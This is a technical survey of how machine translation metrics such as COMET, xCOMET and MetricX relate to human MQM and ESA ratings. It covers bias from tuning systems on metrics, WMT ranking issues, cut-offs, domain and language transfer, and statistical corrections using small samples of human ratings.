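Metrics are very sensitive to some errors and barely sensitive to others, so what a system's score means depends on the kinds of errors it makes. Suppose a metric subtracts 0.05 for either an awkward phrase or a wrong name, while human raters give 1 penalty point for the phrase and 5 for the name. If one system makes mostly awkward phrases and another mostly wrong names, raters will penalize the second much more heavily even when both score 0.85 on the metric.

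A system's mix of errors can change even when the underlying translation model stays the same. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had Gemini 1.0 Pro produce 128 candidate translations of each source segment and used different metrics to choose among them. Their baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model always adds the most probable next token. On Chinese–English user reviews, choosing with MetricX-23 lowered the average penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36.

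In one of their examples, a customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the Chinese text says that the seller has not sent it yet but can do so in the afternoon. Greedy decoding gave a correct but slightly clumsy translation, with a penalty of 1. Selecting with either MetricX-23 or xCOMET gave a smoother version in which the seller says the item is not in stock, and a rater gave it a penalty of 11. MetricX-23 predicted a penalty of 0.26 for the wrong version and 0.66 for the correct one.

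### Systems tuned on the metrics that judge them

That experiment used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding to choose among Gemini's candidates. MBR decoding scores each candidate with a metric, using the other candidates as references, and outputs the one with the highest average score. With a reference-free metric, developers can score each candidate once and take the best. They can also use metrics earlier, to select training data or as a reward during training.

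Choosing the candidate with the highest metric score favors good translations, but also ones that the metric overrates. Suppose that 20 candidates differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that their metric scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. If both are normally distributed, the winner scores 4.2 points above the average candidate but is only 0.8 points better, so metric error accounts for four fifths of the apparent gain. A curve fitted to ordinary translations will therefore predict too low a penalty for the winner.

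Kovacs and colleagues tested this with professional-style MQM ratings of 400 source segments in each of six language pairs. Choosing translations with a single metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding, and in four cases the raters found the result significantly worse. Evaluating with a different metric didn't reveal the problem. Raters preferred greedy decoding to translations chosen with the reference-free MetricX-23, but the largest xCOMET model scored those translations higher, with an average of 84.4 against 82.3 for greedy decoding.

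Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, where they compare two forms of it. In the milder form, they used metrics to pick 80,000 training examples out of 10 million. Each resulting system did best on the metric that had picked its data, but most metrics scored all of them higher than a system trained on random examples. MBR decoding had a stronger effect. When they used COMET to choose among 20 English–Chinese candidates from Tower-v2, a translation model from the company Unbabel, the average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4 while chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8.

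The disagreement between COMET and chrF was concentrated in about a third of the segments. On roughly 63 percent, both scores rose or both fell. Subtracting the same constant from every score would therefore change many scores that need no correction. chrF may itself be biased against translations chosen by a neural metric, so it isn't a neutral standard for comparison.

Language models used as judges have the same problem. When Pombal and colleagues used the judge Prometheus 2 to choose Chinese–English translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but the average COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

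COMET-22's system-level agreement in the 2025 WMT round rose from 0.709 to 0.770 when Lavie and colleagues left out systems that developers had probably tuned on metrics. The remaining systems were mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. BLEU's agreement barely changed, from 0.770 to 0.769, so COMET-22 no longer trailed BLEU. MetricX-25 rose from 0.711 to 0.756, while GPT-4.1 fell from 0.849 to 0.840.

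This fits the explanation that tuning had inflated some systems' COMET scores, but the comparison also changed the mix of systems. The translation-only sentinel gained 0.112, nearly twice as much as COMET-22, although hardly anyone would tune a system on it. Tuned systems may produce text that all networks trained on WMT ratings score highly, or the remaining systems may differ more in fluency, which the sentinel can detect. Either way, Lavie and colleagues are right that developers shouldn't compare versions of a system with a metric that had any part in training it.

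### When metrics alone decide the ranking

Before the human ratings for 2025 were ready, WMT ranked all the systems with a score called AutoRank. It usually combines CometKiwi, xCOMET, MetricX-24 and two prompted judges (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). AutoRank rescales each metric's system averages, using the median and the distance between the best system and the bottom quarter, and then averages the results with equal weight. This was meant to keep any one metric's bias from determining the ranking.

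Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, came first in all but one language pair. The human ratings put it considerably lower, according to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out best in 14 language pairs. The scores for English–Egyptian Arabic show how the combined ranking could favour Shy-hunyuan-MT:

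| | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| xCOMET | 0.388 | 0.267 |
| MetricX-24, predicted penalty | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| AutoRank, where 1 is best | 1.0 | 5.6 |

All three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, and both prompted judges scored Gemini higher. The trained metrics outnumbered the judges, so they decided the ranking. Combining metrics helps only if their errors differ, and the trained metrics may share errors because they had learned from similar ratings. Kocmi, Avramidis and their team had warned that the ranking might favour systems tuned on its metrics, and that some participants had used one of the judging methods as a reward in training. The scores are what tuning on trained metrics would produce, though they don't prove that tuning put Shy-hunyuan-MT first.

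Small biases matter more when systems' averages are close together. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that nine systems' average human ratings covered about 12 percent of the rating scale, while their average scores from reference-free metrics covered only 3 to 6 percent of the metrics' scales. A narrow range is harmless if the metric's errors are equally small, but in the 2023 Chinese–English data, xCOMET's averages for the four weakest systems were within 0.011 of one another, while raters scored the best of the four more than a point above the worst.

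AutoRank also influenced which systems people rated. WMT could afford human evaluation of about 18 systems per language pair, and used AutoRank to choose the eight best small open systems and then the best of the rest. For the others, AutoRank became the official result. A system that AutoRank underrated could therefore miss the human evaluation that would have corrected its rank. As a result, a calibration curve for 2025 is fitted to ratings that cover more overrated systems than a random selection would. For 2026, WMT planned to have people rate every system except obviously bad outliers.

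### Attempts to remove the bias

The most direct remedy is to correct the tuned system's scores. Pombal and colleagues propose MintAdjust, which does this without human ratings. It trains a random forest, an average of many small decision trees, to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics, using only translations by systems that weren't tuned on COMET. The forest's prediction then replaces the tuned system's real COMET score, which removes the excess when that score is much higher than expected from the other metrics.

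Pombal and colleagues tested the correction on WMT 2024, where a version of Tower-v2 that used COMET for MBR decoding had come first in every language pair according to the metrics but not according to the raters. On comparisons between Tower-v2 and the other systems, the correction left COMET's soft pairwise accuracy almost unchanged, at 0.8278 instead of 0.8277. Against the strongest competitors, accuracy rose from 0.678 to 0.685. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.866, but they found that combination by trying several on the same test data, so the result needs confirmation on new data. The other metrics' scores are also somewhat inflated, and the forest passes on part of that inflation.

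Another idea is to give the metric other systems' translations of the same source for comparison. COMETpoly, a group of 2025 WMT entries, can take two. The extra translations could make an unusual translation easier to recognise, but the results suggest they did not remove the bias. When Lavie and colleagues left out the metric-tuned systems, agreement rose from 0.626 to 0.687 for the version that takes two extra translations, about as much as it rose for COMET-22.

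Developers can reduce the problem by choosing translations with several metrics at once. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and took the one with the best average rank. Raters significantly preferred the translations chosen by the best combination of metrics to those from greedy decoding, probably because a translation that one metric wrongly favours seldom scores well on all the others. Combining metrics improves the translations, but evaluators still can't tell how much quality the metric scores represent. Kovacs and colleagues suggest addressing this by training a metric on human ratings of the tuned system's own output, though they expect this to be expensive and doubt that such a metric would work for any other system.

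## Calibrating in advance on other data, languages and domains

Saldías and colleagues inferred from a few plots that calibrating a metric in advance would probably fail, but they didn't test this. They wanted to find out how useful a small sample of a rater's own scores is, so each of their 54 simulations per language pair used only one rater's scores for one system. Their experiments therefore don't show how large the error from calibrating in advance would be.

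### What a held-out test would measure

The direct test would leave out one rater and one system, fit the conversion function to the remaining ratings, and predict the penalties that rater gave that system. The 2020 English–German data could support 42 such tests, one for each combination of rater and machine system, each using the other five raters' scores for the other six systems to fit the function. Splitting the segments at random would make the test too easy, because the same raters and systems would appear in both the fitting data and the test data.

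The errors should be compared with those of two benchmarks. The first ignores the metric and predicts the other systems' average penalty for every segment. If the calibrated metric does no better than this, it is useless for the purpose. The second is a function fitted to the left-out rater's own scores for that system. The gap between its error and that of the function fitted to other data is the accuracy lost by calibrating in advance.

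Let $g(m)$ be the function fitted to the old data, and $f(m)$ the average penalty of translations with metric score $m$ in the new data. The mean squared error on single segments is then

$$E\big[(h-g(m))^2\big] = E\big[(h-f(m))^2\big] + E\big[(f(m)-g(m))^2\big]$$

The first term is the scatter around the new curve, and the second is the error added by using the old one. The error in the predicted average is $E[f(m)-g(m)]$, in which positive and negative differences cancel.

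Suppose that penalties scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 4, and that the new rater gives 2 points more than the old ones at every metric score. The typical error on a single segment rises only from 4 to $\sqrt{16+4} \approx 4.5$, but the predicted average is off by the full 2 points, about twice the gap between the best and worst machine systems in the 2020 English–German data. The order of the translations doesn't change. If the new curve is steeper instead, the average can be right while the predictions for single segments are wrong. For example, the old function may predict 2 points for one half of the translations and 6 for the other, when the correct values are 1 and 7.

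So it matters whether a user wants to rank translations, estimate an average or score single segments. Von Däniken and colleagues' shared xCOMET curve comes close to testing how well advance calibration estimates an average, because each of the 15 systems supplied only about a fifteenth of the ratings used to fit it. The curve's estimate of NLLB-Greedy's average was off by 2 points. All the ratings came from one pool of raters, so a new rater could have added more error.

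### Cut-offs for good translations

Developers who filter training data don't need a full conversion, only the metric score above which a translation is good enough to keep. In *Beyond Correlation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a cut-off still works a year later. They called a translation good if its MQM penalty was at most 4, which rules out major errors, and perfect if the penalty was at most 1. They chose each metric's cut-off using expert ratings from 2022 and applied it to Chinese–English translations from 2023.

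The best cut-off was the one with the highest F-score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of accepted translations that are good) with recall $R$ (the share of good translations that the metric accepts):

$$F = \frac{1.5\,PR}{0.5\,P+R}$$

This version gives precision more weight, because keeping a bad translation usually does more harm than losing a good one. The table shows percentage precision on the 2023 data, with cut-offs either chosen on the same data or taken from 2022. MetricX-23-QE-XL and CometKiwi are reference-free.

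| | Good, 2023 cut-off | Good, 2022 cut-off | Perfect, 2023 cut-off | Perfect, 2022 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-23-XL | 78 | 77 | 66 | 58 |
| COMET | 75 | 76 | 61 | 56 |
| BLEURT-20 | 73 | 74 | 56 | 52 |
| CometKiwi | 79 | 76 | 65 | 53 |
| MetricX-23-QE-XL | 78 | 73 | 67 | 56 |
| Accepting everything | 64 | 64 | 42 | 42 |

The old cut-offs worked almost as well as the new ones for identifying good translations, but they were too lenient for identifying perfect ones. There, CometKiwi's precision fell from 65 to 53 percent. Accepting every translation would give 42 percent, so the old cut-off lost about half of the metric's improvement over that baseline. The F-score fell less, from 65 to 61, because CometKiwi accepted 87 percent of the perfect translations instead of 67 percent.

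The best cut-offs varied a good deal. On the 2022 data, MetricX-23-QE-XL worked best when translations with a predicted penalty of up to 5.5 were counted as good. On the 2023 data, the best limit was 3.6. Cut-offs also differed between language pairs.

But the cut-off can move even if every metric score corresponds to the same quality as before. Accepting every translation whose chance of being good is above two thirds of the best F-score the metric can reach gives the highest F-score. If the best F-score is 0.60, the chance must be above 40 percent, and if it is 0.75, above 50 percent. The cut-off can therefore change with the number of good translations in the data, because the best F-score depends on it.

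Perrella and colleagues also suspect that the quality of the translations affects the cut-offs, and they recommend choosing them on as much rated data as possible. This keeps the cut-off from depending on the quirks of one dataset, but it doesn't make the cut-off right for any particular new dataset. Someone with a reliable conversion function could instead accept every translation with an expected penalty below a fixed limit, and that rule would not depend on the mix of translations.

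### Tables for interpreting a difference between systems

Most people who use a metric compare two systems and want to know whether a gain of, say, half a point means anything. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, answered this with a table based on human ratings of 6,530 pairs of systems at Microsoft, covering 94 languages. For each size of metric difference, they took the 300 pairs with the closest differences and counted how often the raters preferred the same system as the metric. They then smoothed the results with the curve

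$$\text{accuracy}(x) = \frac{\varphi_1}{1+e^{-\varphi_2 x}}$$

where $x$ is the metric difference, $\varphi_1$ the highest accuracy that the metric can reach and $\varphi_2$ the speed at which it gets there. On a scale from 0 to 100, a COMET-22 difference of 0.56 corresponds to 80 percent agreement with the raters and a difference of 0.94 to 90 percent. BLEU needs a difference of 2.34 points for 80 percent and never reaches 90.

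Kocmi and colleagues then tested the table on 1,414 pairs of systems from WMT 2022 and 2023 that they had not used to fit it. The test covered only the order of the systems in each pair, not their scores. Larger differences in metric score again went with higher agreement, but the table's percentages were not always right. COMET-22 agreed with the raters more often than the table predicted, and COMET-21-QE, an older reference-free model, agreed much less often.

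The table also depends on which systems are compared. A BLEU difference of 2 points meant about 90 percent agreement when one system was an improved version of the other, but about 55 percent, barely above chance, when the systems were unrelated. This distinction affected CometKiwi much less.

All the metrics also agreed with raters less often on the newer part of the Microsoft data. CometKiwi's overall accuracy was 84.3 percent for 2019 to 2021 and 74.5 percent for 2022 and 2023. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that agreement fell because the newer systems were closer in quality, the texts came from more domains, or the rating protocol had changed. Hardly any of the systems were large language models, so the percentages may be wrong for the systems that developers compare today.

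In another paper with the short title *Beyond Correlation*, Lo, Knowles and Goutte (2023) asked how large a metric difference must be before human ratings are likely to show a statistically significant difference. They ran a t-test on the human scores for each pair of systems in WMT's data from 2019 to 2022, then used isotonic regression to estimate the probability of a significant result at each metric difference. For a BLEU difference of 2 points, which many researchers treat as clear evidence of improvement, the probability was only 56 percent.

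The difference needed for a probability of 80 percent varied with the kind of text. In the 2022 data, it was 10 BLEU points for news and 23 for e-commerce texts. COMET-22 was steadier, with cut-offs between 0.11 and 0.18. The cut-offs also depended on the rating method. When raters gave overall scores, the cut-off was 0.052 for BLEURT-20 and 5.5 for BLEU. When they used MQM, it was 0.028 for BLEURT-20 and 12.9 for BLEU.

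These cut-offs partly reflect how many segments people rated. If the differences between two systems' human scores on single segments have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difference must be about 2.1 points to be significant in a one-sided test with 250 segments, and 1.0 point with 1,000. Rating four times as many segments halves the required difference, even though the metric and the translations are the same. The table from Microsoft's data avoids most of this problem because it counts which system the raters preferred, not whether the difference was significant.

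WMT repeated the significance analysis with MQM ratings in 2024 and checked it by leaving out one system at a time. For English–German, COMET-22's cut-off was 0.018, the point at which 80 percent of the predicted significant differences should be real. In the check, between 50 and 100 percent were real, depending on the system left out. The range was 53 to 100 percent for xCOMET and 17 to 100 percent for CometKiwi. WMT considered most of the cut-offs reliable, but not CometKiwi's. Still, a developer can't rely on a cut-off if its predictions hold only half the time for systems like theirs. Chance may explain some of the low values, because a single system takes part in few comparisons.

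Cut-offs from different tables aren't interchangeable, even when the metrics share a name. Lo and colleagues give a cut-off of 0.13 for COMET-22, about seven times WMT's figure. They used the version entered in the 2022 competition, which combined two models and probably was scaled differently from the single model most people now run.

All these tables cover only how systems rank against each other. Even with a perfect table, a developer would know how likely system A is to be better than system B, but not whether A's average penalty is 2 or 5.

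### Intervals instead of single predictions

If a converted score is uncertain, one can attach an interval to it. Conformal prediction does this without assuming any particular shape for the errors. It requires $n$ rated translations that played no part in fitting $g$. For each of them, one computes the miss $|h_i - g(m_i)|$, and then sorts the misses from smallest to largest. For a 90 percent interval, the half-width $q$ is the miss at position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up. With 99 rated translations, that is the 90th. The interval for a new translation is

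$$g(m) - q \ \le\ h \ \le\ g(m) + q$$

The interval contains the human score with a probability of at least 90 percent if the new translation and the rated ones are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Random draws from the same systems, raters and texts meet this condition. A new system or rater generally violates it.

When a metric agrees only loosely with human ratings, the method gives wide intervals for single segments. If the misses are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 4 penalty points, $q$ is about 6.6, so a translation with a predicted penalty of 3 gets an interval from 0 to 9.6. That interval includes both a flawless translation and one with a major error and four minor ones.

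The 90 percent is also an average over all translations. If the intervals cover 95 percent of the scores for the nine tenths of translations that are decent, and only 45 percent for the tenth that is bad, overall coverage is still 90 percent. Someone who uses the intervals to find bad translations would be relying on them where they most often miss the score. Computing $q$ separately for each range of predicted penalties, or for each language, helps but requires enough ratings in every group.

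A shift in the average is also hard to detect from intervals for single segments. If the new rater scores 2 points higher than the old ones, as in the earlier example, the intervals cover about 86 percent of the scores instead of 90, but the average over the whole test set is wrong by 2 points.

### New subject areas

Learned metrics are trained mostly on WMT's ratings, which cover news, social media, literary texts and a few other areas. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tests metrics on biomedical translations, using newly collected MQM ratings in 11 language pairs. For metrics trained on human ratings, agreement with the experts dropped substantially relative to word-overlap metrics and neural metrics without such training.

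Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, reanalysed part of these data and found the result less clear. The original study used a form of Kendall's correlation that ignores ties. In the Chinese–English part, so many translations had no errors that no metric consistently beat a baseline that ties every pair. BLEU was also a poor standard of comparison. For English–Russian, its pairwise accuracy was nearly 20 points above the all-ties baseline on biomedical texts but only slightly above it on news, perhaps because biomedical translations are more literal and formulaic. Part of the trained metrics' apparent loss may therefore have come from BLEU performing better on biomedical texts.

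Earlier comparisons had usually changed the systems and the raters along with the subject. Schmidt and colleagues kept both the same. Six systems translated English texts into German, Korean and Chinese, and for each language the same raters used ESA to score news from WMT 2023, documents from the European Medicines Agency, and log entries by shift workers in pharmaceutical and chemical plants. The log entries are full of abbreviations and broken sentences. They belong to a company, so a language model used as a judge is very unlikely to have been trained on them. None of the metrics used reference translations.

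On single segments, the metrics seemed to work well on the new subjects. Their pairwise accuracy was about the same on the factory logs as on news, and slightly higher for English–Chinese. At least one metric always came within about 0.05 of the agreement between two raters. For English–German news, Remedy, a metric trained on preferences between translations, agreed with the raters more than the raters agreed with each other (0.58 against 0.55).

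Schmidt and colleagues suspected that noise in the human scores was hiding differences between domains. To reduce the noise, they averaged several raters' scores for English–German, where news and medical texts had four raters each.

| Pairwise accuracy | News | Medical texts |
|---|---|---|
| One rater against another | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Average of two raters against average of two others | 0.66 | 0.63 |
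| Metrics against one rater | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Metrics against the average of four raters | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The human and metric gains aren't directly comparable, because averaging improves both sets of scores when raters are compared with each other, but only one set when metrics are compared with raters. Averaged human scores raised the metrics' accuracy by 0.06 on news but by only 0.03 on medical texts, although averaging helped the raters about equally on both. Averaging the scores of four metrics brought no meaningful gain, so the metrics probably share many of their errors.

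Schmidt and colleagues had only two raters for the factory logs, so they reduced the noise by averaging over groups of segments from the same system. On single segments, the best metric scored about 0.04 below the agreement between raters. With larger groups, agreement between raters approached 1.0, while the metrics levelled off at around 0.8, as expected if the metrics consistently overrate some systems.

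For whole systems, soft pairwise accuracy on the factory logs was 0.78 to 0.83 for the metrics and 0.96 between raters, according to the paper's summary, although some metrics reached 0.87. On news, the metrics typically scored between 0.85 and 0.91, close to the raters. The gap on the factory logs is large, but six systems form only 15 pairs, so completely reversing three pairs would lower a perfect score to 0.80.

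In one of the reversals, on German translations of medical texts, the raters clearly preferred DeepL to X-ALMA, an open translation model, but the metrics trained on ratings scored X-ALMA higher. On news, both the raters and these metrics had ranked DeepL higher. Schmidt and colleagues didn't find that the metrics favored X-ALMA in Korean or Chinese, so the effect may depend on the language pair as much as on the subject.

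The average level of the scores transferred poorly too. Schmidt and colleagues standardised each rater's and each metric's scores, then compared the averages for each subject. Three metrics trained on human ratings (xCOMET, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi) together scored the factory logs 0.37 standard deviations lower than the raters did. The gap was between 0.30 and 0.45 in all three languages. Remedy scored the logs 0.30 to 0.48 higher than the raters did, and scored medical texts too low. GEMBA, with GPT-4o as the judge, mostly stayed within 0.15 of the raters.

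Standardising makes each set of scores average zero over all the texts, so a metric that is too strict on one subject must look too lenient on another. The figures therefore show that the metrics are stricter on some subjects than on others, but not which subject they score correctly. That difference is enough to make calibration inaccurate, because a function fitted to news would predict too low a quality for the factory logs, even if it ordered the translations of each log entry as well as before.

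xCOMET's error marks suggest why. On news, it found 46 percent of the characters that raters had marked, and 27 percent of its marks were correct. On the factory logs, it found 80 percent, but only 23 percent of its marks were correct, so it was marking far more text. In one example, raters marked two words in the German translation of "Grease line is interrupted near the front end", and xCOMET marked many more. The translation-only sentinel underrated the logs about as much as the trained metrics did, which suggests that the trained metrics penalise the logs' clipped style even when the translation is faithful.

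Metrics can fail even to put translations of memes in the right order. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) compared a human's scores for several ways of producing Russian–English translations with those of three neural reference-free metrics, and the correlations were on average near zero or negative. On the passages with memes, the metrics tended to rank translations made without help high and those based on an analysis of the meme near the bottom, whereas the human ranked them the other way round. The analysis is meant to move the translator away from the literal wording, but the metrics give higher scores to translations that stay close to it.

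### Equal scores in different languages

A COMET score of 0.85 may not mean the same quality for a German translation as for a Japanese one, because COMET can learn cues to the language pair from its training ratings. Lo and colleagues provide evidence about differences between systems rather than the scores themselves. The table gives the metric difference needed for an 80 percent chance that raters find a significant difference. Its middle column combines 12 languages, including German, Czech, Russian and Bengali.

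| | Into English | Into 12 languages with alphabets or similar scripts | Into Chinese and Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| COMET-20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.063 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| BERTScore | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| BLEU | 8.0 | 3.6 | 8.0 |

The difference needed in COMET-22 scores was almost five times as large for translations into English as for the 12 other languages. The number of rated segments can't plausibly explain this ratio, because, all else being equal, the other languages would have needed about 22 times as many rated segments as English. The systems translating into English may have been closer in quality, or their raters may have been less consistent. BERTScore, which isn't trained on human ratings, varied less than the other metrics. Lo and colleagues suggest that trained metrics may have been fitted too closely to the human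 scores in their training data.

Other data show smaller differences between language pairs. In WMT's 2024 analysis, COMET-22's cut-offs were 0.018 for English–German, 0.017 for English–Spanish and 0.021 for Japanese–Chinese. xCOMET's were 0.022, 0.025 and 0.046, so a gap of 0.03 between two systems would be convincing for English–German but not for Japanese–Chinese. In the Microsoft data, CometKiwi behaved similarly for translations into and out of English and for pairs with Chinese, Japanese or Korean, while chrF did not. Whether a score difference transfers between languages evidently depends on the metric, and users can't assume it does just because the metric has COMET in its name.

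rankedCOMET's ranks make languages look comparable, because the median translation gets the same score in every language pair. If nearly all the German translations are flawless and nearly all the Maasai ones are unusable, their medians still match. Ranks also depend on which other systems take part, since adding ten bad systems raises the rank of every good translation. The method therefore removes differences in scale between languages along with any real difference in quality.

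MetricX-25's label specifies only the type of score, MQM or ESA. It doesn't identify the rater, the system or the subject, so a network that has learned the usual pattern of ESA scores can't adjust its predictions if next month's ESA raters are stricter.

Human scores don't provide a common scale for languages either. Saldías and colleagues also used ratings from 2021, in which Facebook's entry had an average MQM penalty of 1.05 for English–German and an average score of 92.75 out of 100 for English–Russian. A different company organised the ratings for each language pair, and the two used different versions of MQM. Even with a single version, different people rate each language, so a difference in average scores may come from the raters as much as from the translations. To test whether equal metric scores mean equal quality in German and Russian, researchers would first need human scores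 that are comparable across the two languages.

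## Calibrating on a small sample of current ratings

When the rater or the system changes, a function fitted to old ratings can miss the average penalty by a point or more. Collecting a few new ratings can avoid this problem. If the current rater scores a random sample of the system's translations, the sample average is an unbiased estimate of the average for the whole test set. The metric is then needed only to reduce the sampling error, which it can do without being calibrated.

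In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) introduced this approach to language evaluation, applying it to summaries and answers to questions. They used the metric as a control variate, a quantity that correlates with human ratings and whose overall average is easy to compute. Saldías and colleagues applied the method to translation, with newer metrics.

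### Correcting a sample average

Suppose a test set has 700 segments. A rater scores 100 of them, chosen at random, and the average penalty is 2.6. The metric scores all 700, and its average is 0.80 on the sample and 0.82 on the whole test set, so the sample probably contains slightly worse translations than the rest. Among the rated segments, a drop of 0.1 in the metric score goes with 1.2 more penalty points. The difference of 0.02 then corresponds to 0.24 points, and the corrected estimate of the average penalty for the whole test set is 2.6 − 0.24 = 2.36.

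As a formula, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \bar h_n - b\,(\bar m_n - \bar m)$$

where $\bar h_n$ and $\bar m_n$ are the average human and metric scores on the $n$ rated segments, $\bar m$ is the metric's average on the whole test set, and $b$ is the slope (here –12, because penalties rise as metric scores fall).

Averaged over all possible random samples, $\bar m_n$ equals $\bar m$, so the correction averages zero for any fixed slope and the estimate stays unbiased. If the metric overrates a system by the same amount on every segment, which is one form of the system dependence described earlier, the excess is in both metric averages and cancels out. The estimate may be biased if the sample isn't random, for example if the rater scores the first ten documents.

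The correction also changes the variance of the estimate. If $s_h$ and $s_m$ are the standard deviations of the human and metric scores and $r$ is their correlation, then

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(s_h^2 - 2b\,r\,s_h s_m + b^2 s_m^2\right)$$

This variance is smallest when $b = r\,s_h/s_m$, the slope of the least-squares line. It is then $s_h^2(1-r^2)/n$, compared with $s_h^2/n$ for the plain sample average. Drawing from a finite test set reduces both variances by the same factor. If the goal is to estimate the system's average on all texts of this kind, the test set of $N$ segments is itself only a sample, and the variance is $1 - r^2(1-n/N)$ times that of the plain sample average. This ratio is still about $1-r^2$ when the rated sample is small relative to the test set.

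In the 2022 study, BLEURT-extended's correlation with a single rater's penalties averaged 0.41 for English–German and 0.46 for Chinese–English. By the formula, the typical error should fall by about 9 percent for English–German ($\sqrt{1-0.41^2} \approx 0.91$) and 11 percent for Chinese–English ($\sqrt{1-0.46^2} \approx 0.89$). Saldías and colleagues don't make this calculation, but their experiments can be used to check it. For each rater and system, they drew 100 random samples at each of ten sizes, from 5 to 50 percent of the segments, and compared the estimates with the rater's actual average. With BLEURT as the control variate, the average error fell from 0.171 to 0.158 points for English–German (about 8 percent) and from 0.290 to 0.260 for Chinese–English (about 10 percent). These reductions are close to the predicted ones, although the experiments included some human translations that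 the correlations left out.

Variance is inversely proportional to the number of ratings, so $r^2$ is also the fraction by which the metric reduces the number of ratings needed for the same accuracy. For a small sample, that reduction is about 17 percent at a correlation of 0.41 and about 21 percent at 0.46. Halving the number of ratings would take a correlation of 0.71.

Disagreement among raters limits the savings further. Chaganty and colleagues separate the variance of the average rater's judgement from the noise of single ratings. If $\gamma$ is the noise divided by that variance, and $\rho$ is the metric's correlation with the average judgement, the method needs fewer ratings by a factor of

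$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho^2+\gamma}$$

When raters gave summaries an overall score from 1 to 3, $\gamma$ was 1.00, so even a perfect metric would have only halved the number of ratings needed. When raters instead corrected the summaries, and the amount of editing served as the score, $\gamma$ fell to 0.36.

In tests on 10,000 judgements, existing metrics reduced the number of ratings needed by only 7 to 13 percent. These were mostly older metrics such as ROUGE, which counts shared words. If raters had been perfectly consistent, the same metrics would have saved about 30 to 40 percent. Chaganty and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimator based on the same ratings and metric has a lower worst-case variance than theirs. Larger savings therefore require a better metric, more consistent raters or further assumptions about the data.

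### The cost of a wrong slope

The correction needs a slope, and one could borrow it from old ratings. To see what an error in the slope costs, measure both scores in standard deviations, so that the best slope is $r$. Relative to the plain sample average, the variance is then

$$1 - 2br + b^2 = (1-r^2) + (b-r)^2$$

For a metric with a correlation of 0.4, this gives:

| Slope used | Relative variance |
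|---|---|
| 0 (metric ignored) | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 (best) | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.20 |

A slope twice the right size removes all the gain in precision, and a slope of 1 makes the estimate less precise than ignoring the metric, but the estimate is unbiased in both cases. An old conversion function that is 2 points too low makes the predicted average 2 points too low.

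Borrowing a slope that is too small is safer than borrowing one that is too large. In the earlier example of two raters who ranked translations alike but spread their penalties differently, the right slopes were 12 for the first rater and 24 for the second. Using 24 for the first rater, twice the right slope, does not reduce the variance at all, while using 12 for the second, half the right slope, still achieves three quarters of the possible reduction.

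*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) turned the same idea into a general framework that also covers quantities such as quantiles and regression coefficients. For an average, the original version uses a slope of 1, so a one-point difference between predictions counts as a one-point difference between ratings. This works well when the metric predicts penalties on the right scale.

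*PPI++* (2023) replaces the 1 with a tuning parameter λ, which it estimates from the data. At λ = 0, the result depends only on the human ratings. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes λ as a constant between 0 and 1, but metrics on other scales need larger values. The earlier example used a slope of 400 to convert metric scores to ESA scores.

*PPI++* presents its estimator as never worse than using the human ratings alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only in the limit of many ratings, because estimating λ from a few adds an error of its own. For normally distributed scores and a very large unrated set, their result gives a relative variance of

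$$\frac{n-(n-2)r^2}{n-1}$$

which is below 1 only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. At a correlation of 0.4, the metric starts to help with nine ratings. The relative variance is 0.97 with ten ratings, 0.88 with 30 and 0.85 with 100.

A slope borrowed from old ratings also gives 0.88 if it is half or one and a half times the right size. It would therefore do better than a slope estimated from fewer than 30 new ratings. So old ratings may still be useful for setting the slope when new ones are very scarce, even if they don't help to estimate the average.

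MQM penalties are far from normally distributed, so these numbers are probably optimistic. In a test by Mani and colleagues on protein data, predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. At that correlation, the rule for normal data implies an improvement from four labels onwards, but the improvement appeared only from about ten. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, also found that PPI++ can do worse than human ratings alone when ratings are scarce. They attribute this to least-squares regression being unstable on small samples, and propose regression methods that are less sensitive to unusual data points. Saldías and colleagues saw no appreciable loss with samples as small as 30 segments, though they advise caution at that size.

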